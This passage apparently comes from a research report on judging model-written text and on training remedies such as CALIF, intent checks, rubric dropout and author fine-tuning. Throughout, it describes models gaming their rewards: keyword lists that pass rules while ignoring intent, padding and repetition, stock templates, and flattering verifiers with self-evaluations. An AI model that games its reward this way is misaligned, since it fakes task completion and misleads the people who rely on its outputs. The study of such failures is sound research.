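Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two readers. Kappa was 0.41 among trained writers and 0.08 among general readers when they judged which excerpt was better written. If they calculated kappa from choices between human and machine text, two trained writers agreed on about 77% of pairs and two general readers on about 55%. One trained writer's choice is therefore a moderately good guide to another's, but one general reader's choice is almost no help in predicting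 another's.

Agreement also depends on the texts being judged. When the machine excerpts came from models fine-tuned on a single author's books, kappa rose to 0.67 among the trained writers but reached only 0.12 among general readers.

### Is disagreement error or taste?

Chakrabarty and colleagues expected general readers to agree less because their tastes are diverse. A kappa of 0.08 is consistent with diverse tastes, but also with frequent guessing. The readers weren't all guessing, since as a group they preferred machine text, but we can't tell from that preference how much guessing there was.

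*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that researchers too readily treat disagreement as error. People may disagree because an item is ambiguous, they are unsure, or more than one answer is right. If a new volunteer prefers a note with step-by-step instructions and an experienced one prefers a brief reminder, neither is wrong. Averaging their votes would hide that they need different notes.

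Asking the same person twice can help to distinguish a settled preference from a guess, because people usually repeat a settled preference but often don't repeat a guess. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends this check especially for subjective tasks, which it compares to naming a favourite ice cream flavour. Different people may give different answers, but each person should give the same answer both times.

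In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of model answers, then returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, though with so few repeats that gap could be chance. Participants could also switch to "about the same", which counted as a change, so 59% is further from random than it looks.

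If readers repeated their own choices only 68% of the time, that inconsistency would also limit how often they agreed with each other. Suppose readers must pick one output from each pair, and each pick independently matches the reader's settled preference 80% of the time. A reader who judged the same pair twice would make the same choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two readers with identical tastes would also agree on only 68% of pairs, and a developer who saw that figure might wrongly conclude that their tastes differed.

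In other kinds of labelling, disagreement reflects both taste and error. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled social influence techniques before and after a long round of practice. On Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is zero at chance level, they agreed with their own earlier labels at 0.44 on average and with one another at about 0.32. Experts were more consistent with themselves than non-experts, at 0.51 against 0.39. People therefore differed from one another in some stable ways, but their own labels also shifted a good deal. Some of that shift may be learning, since people who improve with practice will change some of their answers.

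Two reviewers can agree with each other more than with their own past judgements. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, more strongly than either annotator's new scores did with their old ones. Many of those texts had received widely different scores at first, and extreme scores tend to move towards the middle on a second try, which may explain part of the convergence.

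*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.98 between annotators for tweets they labelled within a minute of each other, and a kappa 0.33 lower when more than a day separated them. The delay may not be the cause, because the long gaps were concentrated in later batches, when academic deadlines were interrupting the work. Agreement of 0.98 on sentiment is also so high that the annotators may have conferred.

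### What a majority vote adds

Suppose the food bank wants to know which of two notes most volunteers would choose, and each reader independently picks that note 65% of the time. The majority of three readers will be right about 72% of the time, because all three pick that note 27% of the time and exactly two do 44% of the time. With five readers, the majority is right 76% of the time, and with seven, 80%.

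Two readers can't settle a disagreement by majority vote, but their disagreements show which verdicts are doubtful. They would disagree on about 46% of pairs. When they agreed, they would be right about 78% of the time.

These gains depend on the readers making different mistakes. Suppose instead that 20% of the pairs contain something that misleads most of the panel, such as a longer note that the staff find thorough but volunteers won't finish. Each reader matches the wider verdict on only 25% of those pairs and on 75% of the others, so the average is still 65%. The majority then does as follows:

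| Readers | Ordinary pairs | Misleading pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 16% | 71% |
| 5 | 90% | 10% | 74% |

Extra readers make the panel worse on the misleading pairs, and no panel of this kind would get above 80% overall, however large it was. Five content designers who learned the same conventions may share this kind of bias. Adding a few people who use the interface would probably help more than adding five more designers.

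When the food bank has to choose between two particular notes, it can use the majority vote of several reviewers. It should also record the individual votes, because the majority verdict is the same whether the vote was three to two or unanimous.

### What one reviewer can do well

A single reviewer is good at finding things that other people can check. If a reviewer notices that 30 of 40 notes open with "not just a chore", anyone can count them. The experiment with planted habits also suggested that recognising a defined pattern depends less on taste than reaching an overall verdict does.

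A single reviewer can also reject a model for a clear failure, because one confirmed example shows that the model can fail. For example, an interface rewrite that no longer warns users that a deletion is permanent is unsafe, even if ten people like its tone. But a reviewer who reads 60 randomly chosen outputs without seeing a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 5%, at 95% confidence.

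A lone reviewer's consistency can be tested by repeating some pairs without telling them which ones. The food bank could show 20 of its 100 pairs again several days later, with the sides swapped and mixed in with new pairs. A reviewer who picks the same note each time has a stable preference. One who keeps picking the left-hand note has a position bias, and one who picks a different note about half the time on difficult pairs is probably guessing. Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate, since 15 matches out of 20 are compatible with a true consistency rate from 51% to 91%. The repeats shouldn't count as extra evidence for either model.

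*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a study in which eight people rated how alike model answers were. The study included repeated pairs, as well as catch items to test the raters' attention. The food bank could use a pair of identical notes as a catch item, because a reviewer who strongly prefers one of them isn't reading closely.

A reviewer can apply an odd standard consistently, so consistency is only limited evidence that their judgement can be trusted. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports that its author, working alone, labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents and gave repeated phrases the same analysis more than 99% of the time, even weeks or months apart. The paper notes that this doesn't show a second annotator would have applied the scheme in the same way, and that repeated phrases are the easiest place to be consistent.

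### When to add a second reviewer or a panel

The number of reviewers should match the claim a developer wants to make:

| Claim | Suitable judges |
|---|---|
| The model repeats a phrase or makes a serious error | One reviewer, who gives the examples |
| The model writes the way its maker wants | The maker, with hidden repeats |
| The verdict doesn't depend on one person's standard | At least one more reviewer who had no part in the training |
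| The people who will read the text prefer it | A panel of those people |

Small teams can't always use more than one reviewer. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model built by three people, who couldn't read hundreds of replies for every saved version, so another model, Kimi K3, did most of the grading. The paper states plainly that the only human rating of replies was the first author's blind comparison of two training stages on 30 prompts. That comparison is enough to help choose between two versions during development, but it can't establish what Tamil speakers prefer.

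A second reviewer should judge some of the same pairs without seeing the first one's verdicts. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) had three annotators rate the same 50 pairs of texts, so the researchers could measure agreement. In a separate preference study, one blinded annotator judged each of 30 pairs, so they could not measure agreement on those preferences. If two reviewers often disagree, their votes don't show which of them is closer to other readers. Comparing their reasons may reveal that the question was unclear, but if their tastes really differ, more people need to judge the pairs.

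A panel is also necessary when the expected preference is small. If win rates vary between reviewers with a standard deviation of 10 points, one reviewer who favours the new model 55% of the time could easily come from a population that favours the old one on average. Averaging over four reviewers reduces the standard error from differences in taste to 5 points, and averaging over 25 reduces it to 2.

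A developer with a panel of reviewers can test whether the result depends on one person. Annotators in *JudgmentBench* (2026) chose between outputs of different quality levels and preferred the higher-quality one 66.9% of the time. That figure stayed between 66.1% and 67.5% when each annotator was removed in turn, although individual annotators' results varied substantially. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected preferences about advertising in model answers, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and found that overall preferences in the two halves matched closely, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1. Pooled preferences can therefore be stable even when individuals disagree, but a bias shared by most of the panel would appear in both halves.

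Ten designers who had no part in making the interface model could each judge nine of the 90 items. That would take no more judgements than the maker's own review and would cut the error from individual taste by about two-thirds. The people who see the new error messages on screen should judge whether the messages help anyone fix an error.

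## What reduces the fault?

Most tested remedies change how training scores a single answer. They can discourage hollow or bloated answers, but they do little to stop a model from using the same opening in forty different notes. The evidence for these remedies comes almost entirely from model judges. People have judged the results mainly where developers changed the example texts instead.

### CALIF's likelihood limits

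Yoon and colleagues propose a remedy called CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following). Within limits, it restores the part of the reward that programmed rules leave out, which is how probable the answer would be if the user had made the request without the constraint.

A bonus for probable answers needs limits because a simple version led to long, repetitive text. The bonus depended on the average log probability per token, which repetition raises because a sentence the model has already written several times is easy to predict. Suppose an answer of 50 tokens averages −1.5, and the model then repeats its last sentence for another 200 tokens, which average −0.1. The average for the whole answer rises to −0.38, and the bonus rises from 22% to 68% of its maximum.

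CALIF takes its limits from two answers that the starting model writes before training. One answers the request with the constraint, and its average log probability given the request alone sets the lower limit. The other answers the request without the constraint and sets the upper limit. Suppose these are −1.8 and −1.2 for a food-bank note that must contain "shelf" exactly five times. Three notes that all meet the constraint would then score as follows:

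| Note | Average log probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A list of keywords | −3.0 | 1 |
| An explanation that uses "shelf" naturally | −1.5 | 1.1 |
| An explanation padded with repeated phrases | −0.4 | 0 |

A note below the lower limit keeps its reward for following the rules but gets no bonus. A note between the limits gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. A note above the upper limit gets nothing, even if it meets every constraint.

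The bonus is small, but GRPO magnifies small differences between scores. If a group contains two keyword lists that score 1 and two explanations that score 1.1, the average is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the adjusted scores are −1 and +1. A bonus of 0.001 would produce the same adjusted scores. This may be why CALIF improved compliance without lowering quality at every bonus the researchers tried on Qwen3-1.7B, from 0.001 to 1.

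The table gives the averages for the five model settings on IFBench, with GPT-5.6 Sol rating quality from 1 to 10:

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting models) | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Rules alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Training on rules alone increased compliance but lowered the quality of answers on prompts where they passed both before and after training. With CALIF, quality on such prompts stayed almost the same, but the gain in compliance was less than half as large.

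One user asked for definitions of four kinds of musical piece, in a list marked with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. The model trained on rules alone listed the four names without defining them and scored 1. The CALIF model defined all four in the required format and scored 6.

Each limit prevents a different failure. Without the lower limit, Qwen3-1.7B's answers shrank to an average of 106 tokens and their quality fell to 2.16. Without the upper limit, they grew to 780 tokens and quality fell to 3.51. With both limits, they averaged 550 tokens and scored 4.01, close to the starting model in both length and quality.

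On the three benchmarks that use rubrics, CALIF beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on rules alone beat them in 14. Three of CALIF's five exceptions were on utility, though it never fell by more than a point. The evidence that CALIF prevents harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes answers more useful. When GPT-5.6 Sol compared CALIF's answers directly with those of the rule-trained models, CALIF won 78% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The researchers didn't run that comparison against the starting models, though a developer would need that result before replacing one.

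CALIF adds little computation. The starting model writes two extra answers per prompt before training, and during training it scores each new answer at most once more. A model judge can supply the bonus instead, but it requires more computation. When Yoon and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge with Tülu 3 8B, response quality was slightly higher than under CALIF (5.43 against 5.23), but constraint satisfaction was lower (26.89 against 29.78). The judge had an advantage on quality because training and evaluation used the same grading instructions.

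CALIF cannot detect templates. Its limits come from the starting model's own answers, so if that model opens most notes with "not just a chore", a new note with the same opening will tend to fall within them. A plainer note may be less probable and miss the bonus.

### Checking the intent

An intent check asks a language model directly whether an answer does what the user wanted. In the version that Guo and colleagues built, a judge works out the intent behind the instruction and gives the answer 1 if it fully meets that intent and 0 if it doesn't. The other checks together also give 1 or 0, and the two results are multiplied:

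reward = intent check × other checks

A list of keywords that satisfies every programmed rule would therefore earn nothing.

The check roughly halved the share of trap prompts on which the model took a shortcut, to 7.60%. With programmed rules as the only reward, the rate reached as high as 65.74%. A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not solve the problem. Programs counted the shortcuts by matching known patterns, so neither figure includes shortcuts the researchers hadn't anticipated.

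Models still learned to follow instructions with the intent check in place. Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score rose from 72.64% to 83.73%, and its average on 12 tests of general ability barely changed. These results are for the complete method, which also selects training prompts of suitable difficulty, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the intent check.

The main drawback is that a judge model, usually Qwen2.5-32B, has to evaluate every answer during training. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained with a judge of its own size, its IFEval score still reached 81.89%, but its general average fell from 66.95 to 64.70.

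A pass-or-fail question about intent works well for catching hollow answers, because they plainly don't do what the user asked. The stock food-bank note is harder to catch, because it gives volunteers a reason for sorting tins and a judge might well pass it.

### Stronger verifiers and rubric dropout

When a rubric is used, the most obvious remedy is a verifier that makes fewer mistakes. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier reduced the loss of quality, but a model judge still preferred the starting models.

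Upgrading the verifier again may not help much. On the starting model's answers, GPT-5 agreed with the judge panel on about 93% of criteria, barely more than GPT-OSS-120B's 92%. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller and probably cheaper model, agreed on 90% to 91%. But the researchers didn't train against GPT-OSS-20B, so they can't show whether it would stay that accurate once a model started to exploit its errors.

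*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the low-compute verifier but removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step. Many rubrics share generic criteria such as "well-organized", which a model can satisfy on every prompt by opening with a tidy bulleted summary. Removing criteria at random means that no single trick is rewarded every time. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

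Dropout makes the reward less reliable for an answer that depends on one criterion. Suppose two notes each beat their group's average by 6 points. One gets its whole lead from a criterion worth 6 points, and the other leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. If training drops each criterion half the time, both notes keep an average lead of 3 points. But the first note's lead is either 6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second note's lead has a standard deviation of 1.2. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks more than it slows broad improvement, though they call this an intuition.

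They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to different prompts using different rubrics. The table shows Sonnet's average scores for steps 400 to 600, late in training, and the best score that training without dropout reached at any point.

| Model and subject | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Best without dropout |
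|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout raised the late score in 11 of the 12 cases and left it unchanged in the other. It slowed the decline without preventing it. With half the criteria dropped, the 8B science model still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

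The smaller gains may be due to chance, because nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The researchers trained the 4B medical model with 50% dropout twice. One run averaged 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other 23.1, which is no better than the model without dropout. A gain of one or two points is therefore weak evidence. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the 8B science model are more convincing, partly because both dropout rates produced them.

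With 60% of the criteria dropped, the 8B medical model scored 27.7, slightly below the model trained on the full rubric, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because when one is dropped, the other can still reward the same trick. If a rubric states a requirement twice and each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both copies disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group together. This raised the late scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8 comes from comparing the later of two runs for each method. In the earlier runs, grouping scored 1.1 points lower.

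There is some evidence that dropout reduces templates. Without dropout, answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. The 8B science model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, averaged 0.295 without dropout, 0.347 with it and 0.356 with grouped criteria. Higher entropy means the model spreads probability more evenly across possible next tokens, but it doesn't measure how similar finished answers are to one another.

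Dropout requires no extra calls to the verifier and only a small change to the code. At the prices Yang and colleagues list, a verifier as strong as Claude Sonnet 4.6 would cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. Neither remedy adds criteria that are missing from the rubric.

### Criteria that penalise faults

A rubric can also penalise padding, repetition or stock phrasing. Under the invented rubric for the food bank, the stock note scored 10 out of 10 once it included the sentence "Older tins go out first", while the plain note scored 7. Suppose the food bank adds a criterion worth −4 for sentences that would suit another organisation with a few nouns changed. A note that avoids this fault gains 4 points, so the maximum score rises to 14. The stock note stays at 10 points, or 71%, and the plain note rises to 11, or 79%. Any penalty above 3 points would put the plain note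 ahead.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose adding rubric criteria against known tricks and giving more weight to any the rubric already has, but they tested neither change. They and Yang and colleagues both describe earlier work that added such criteria after models had learned to persuade the verifier by writing long evaluations of their own answers. Neither group reports how well the criteria worked. Someone also has to write the criteria, and a model may then learn a trick they don't cover.

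One response is to keep revising the rubric during training. Some earlier methods do this by comparing pairs of answers and turning the differences into new criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose own rubrics stayed fixed, suggest this as a next step. Expert readers could point out the differences, for example by explaining why they prefer the starting model's answer to one that scores higher.

Even a revised rubric scores one text at a time, so it can't detect an opening that recurs across forty notes.

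### Stopping early

Stopping training at the right moment could help more than dropout does. The 8B science model trained without dropout reached a best score of 67.5, about 10 points above the average late in training with dropout. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. The right moment is also hard to identify, because the training score usually keeps rising past it.

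A developer could check each saved version with stronger judges, but this is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs only the model in training, which they call the self-internalisation gap. They put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the model finds those answers with the rubric in view and without it:

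gap = average log probability without the rubric − average log probability with it

Suppose the answers have an average log-probability of −0.8 per token with the rubric and −1.1 without it. If training narrows the gap from −0.3 to −0.1, the model has come closer to writing without the rubric what it would write with it. When the gap stops narrowing, the model has probably stopped learning to follow the rubric.

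In all four main training runs, the gap closely followed the judge panel's rubric score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising almost to the end. The runs lasted at least 450 steps, so a peak that could be up to 100 steps off is a rough guide to when to stop. The researchers found the match after training had finished, and they don't report stopping a run when the gap peaked. Anyone doing so would have to judge during training whether a dip was noise or the start of a decline.

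A more basic limit is that the gap detects failure to learn the rubric but not faults in the rubric itself. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the gap kept closing until the end of training. Yet when the panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the starting model to the final one on most medical prompts. A developer who relied on the gap would have let the answers keep getting longer.

A simpler rule is to stop training when scores on general tests begin to fall. Guo and colleagues attribute this rule to the Tülu 3 project, but object that it gives up some instruction following to protect other abilities and does not fix the flaw in the reward. Both objections apply to any stopping rule, but stopping takes almost no extra effort and works alongside the other remedies.

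### Training on one author's books

The best evidence from human readers concerns the texts a model learns from. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 authors and asked each version to imitate its author. They then repeated their blinded comparison of machine excerpts with excerpts by MFA-trained writers. The table shows how often readers chose the machine excerpt when the models had only instructions and samples, and after fine-tuning.

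| Readers | Better written, prompted | Better written, fine-tuned | Closer in style, prompted | Closer in style, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | 27% | 58% | 29% | 74% |
| General | 57% | 70% | 51% | 80% |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference on both questions. They preferred the fine-tuned model's prose only modestly (the 95% interval is about 52% to 63%), but the rate was well above the 27% for prompted models. On writing quality, fine-tuning improved the models' results against the human writers for 24 of the 30 authors.

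No reader compared the fine-tuned model directly with the model it came from. The figures for prompting also combine three models, while the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-4o. Even so, the change is so large that fine-tuning very probably improved the prose in these experts' judgment.

Pangram, the detection program, flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned excerpts as AI-written, compared with nearly all the prompted ones. Features such as clichés could explain 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' choices for the prompted excerpts, but only a statistically insignificant 1.3% for the fine-tuned ones. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning removed the stylistic quirks that put experts off. The drop to 1.3% supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because clichés have little to explain when the detector flags almost nothing.

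Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, ranging from $25 to $276. This excludes the work of turning short excerpts into a book and any payment for the right to use the texts, which is the subject of the lawsuits that prompted the study. Models fine-tuned on authors with more published text didn't produce better results.

This remedy uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the stage that removed most of the variety in the Olmo 3 Think models. The results probably differ because this remedy trains on one skilled writer's prose, whereas the Olmo models were trained on text by two language models. But a model trained on one author may repeat that author's habits in every text. Readers couldn't have noticed this repetition because they saw pairs of excerpts.

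### Training on professional edits

A food bank has no collected works to train on, but it could ask a good editor to correct its notes. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 model-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, each with a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. They trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of original and edited paragraphs to predict which version was better, what score each would get, or both.

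The best reward model chose the preferred text in 74.3% of 4,729 judgements from five collections. GPT-4o without examples did so in 40.9%, which is worse than guessing. But on the one collection in which members of the public voted, the reward model scored 51%. It had learned professional writers' preferences, which don't predict what other readers will choose.

The researchers then used the reward model to improve drafts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to find and rewrite weak passages in a draft. For each of 100 drafts, the editing model produced 20 revisions, and the reward model picked the best. Nine professional writers compared the original draft, the picked revision and a randomly chosen revision, with three writers ranking each set.

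On average, the chosen revision ranked 1.58, the random one 2.09 and the draft 2.26, where 1 is best. Editing alone helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from choosing well among the revisions. Even the random revision had an advantage, because the researchers had already discarded any that scored below the draft.

When two versions scored within half a point of each other, a writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time, but this rose to 80% when the gap was more than 3 points. A developer could therefore keep the draft unless a revision beats its score by a clear margin.

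This method multiplies the work of writing, since every draft needs 20 revisions and 20 scores. Testing it is expensive too. The 300 rankings cost $3,000, because the writers earned $100 for every ten sets they ranked.

The study used the reward model only to choose among finished texts. Training a model against it would exploit its weaknesses far more than choosing among 20 revisions does, because training involves thousands of updates. Li and colleagues' general reward model, for example, led to answers of 710 words. A reward model trained on edits might reward padding less, since editors often cut text, but it still scores one text at a time.

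### Rewarding variety across outputs

Distribution fine-tuning, the commercial method that Rosmine promotes, targets repetition more directly by bringing a model's outputs, as a set, closer to a set of human texts. The method is proprietary, but the squared MMD, which measures the distance between two sets of texts, shows how such an objective can work. Rosmine's own results still need independent confirmation, preferably with human readers.

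Changing one model-written text alters the squared MMD in proportion to that text's average similarity to the model's other texts, minus its average similarity to the human ones. A developer could therefore reward each text by

average similarity to human texts − average similarity to the model's other texts

Suppose the stock food-bank note has a similarity of 0.3 to the human notes and 0.8 to the model's other notes. Its reward is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. A plainer note that scores 0.3 on both gets 0, so training favours it. If the model then writes every note in the plain style, its notes become more similar to each other and the reward falls. No single style can therefore keep its advantage, whereas one could if the check scored each note separately.

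A model could also hack a reward for variety by writing off-topic text, which would differ from its other notes. Rosmine's fine-tuned models drifted off topic at a higher temperature. The reward would need to be combined with a check on the content.

Fine-tuning on varied human examples is a less experimental method. It worked for Skobelev and colleagues with survey answers and programming solutions, but essays or notes may be harder to match.

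### Why banning phrases brings substitutes

A developer can also forbid overused phrases while the model is writing. The simplest method sets the probability of a forbidden token to zero, but this also blocks the token where it belongs, such as "testament" in a note about a will. A more careful method checks for the whole phrase, then returns to where it began and generates a different continuation, which takes some extra computing time.

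Either way, the probability of the banned option passes to the options that remain, and the most probable of these often have the same shape. Suppose the model chooses among four openings for the food-bank note:

| Opening | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| "… is not just a chore; it is …" | 50% | 0% |
| "… is more than a chore; it is …" | 25% | 50% |
| "… is not merely a chore but …" | 15% | 30% |
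| "Put the tins with the nearest date …" | 10% | 20% |

After the ban, 80% of the notes still open by saying that a chore is more than a chore, down from 90%. A phrase count would not detect this, because the banned phrase itself disappears completely. Banning the next two phrases would solve the problem in this example, but a real model can produce many more variants.

Evidence from real models is indirect. In the Olmo 3 Think line, stories became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning during fine-tuning, which shows that wording can change while patterns remain. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* cites a study by Russell and colleagues, who found that neither paraphrasing nor rewriting text to sound human removed every sign of AI authorship, including formulaic structure as well as vocabulary. A direct test would be to ban a list of phrases and count grammatical templates and repeated arguments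 before and after.

If readers object to one particular phrase, banning it still removes that irritation with little downside. Bans are less suitable as a training check, because the count of banned phrases can fall to zero while the underlying habit remains.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Remedy | Fault it mainly addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CALIF | Hollow answers | Tested with model judges |
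| Intent check | Hollow answers | Tested with programs that match known shortcuts |
| Stronger verifier | Points for things the answer doesn't do | Tested with model judges |
| Rubric dropout | Tricks that work on many prompts, including some templates | Tested with a model judge |
| Criteria that penalise faults | Bloat and stock phrasing within one text | Mostly proposed |
| Self-internalisation gap | Decline caused by verifier errors | Matched model judges' scores after training |
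| One author's books | Clichés and a generic style | Blinded experts and general readers |
| Choosing among edits | Clichés and redundancy | Rankings by professional writers |
| Distribution fine-tuning | Templates | Developer's own results |
| Banned phrases | Exact repeated wording | Indirect |

Of these remedies, only fine-tuning on one author's books has support from a large blinded study with both expert and general readers. Those readers compared the model with human writers, but a developer needs to know whether training improved the model. Li and colleagues came closer to testing this with their small scorer, PrefBERT, because people rated the model both before and after training, but the raters were the researchers themselves.

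Existing methods address bloated text least directly. CALIF's upper limit stops a model from padding its answer with repetition, but a long answer full of relevant but unnecessary facts could stay within both limits. A strong verifier will reward those facts if the rubric includes them. A word limit or a penalty for padding is easy to add, and Mahmoud and colleagues list testing such penalties as future work.

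Research on templates still lacks a test in which readers compare sets of outputs. Researchers could give the same eight prompts to a model trained with rubric dropout and one trained on the full rubric, then ask readers which set of outputs they would rather receive. This would show whether the difference in entropy is large enough for readers to notice.
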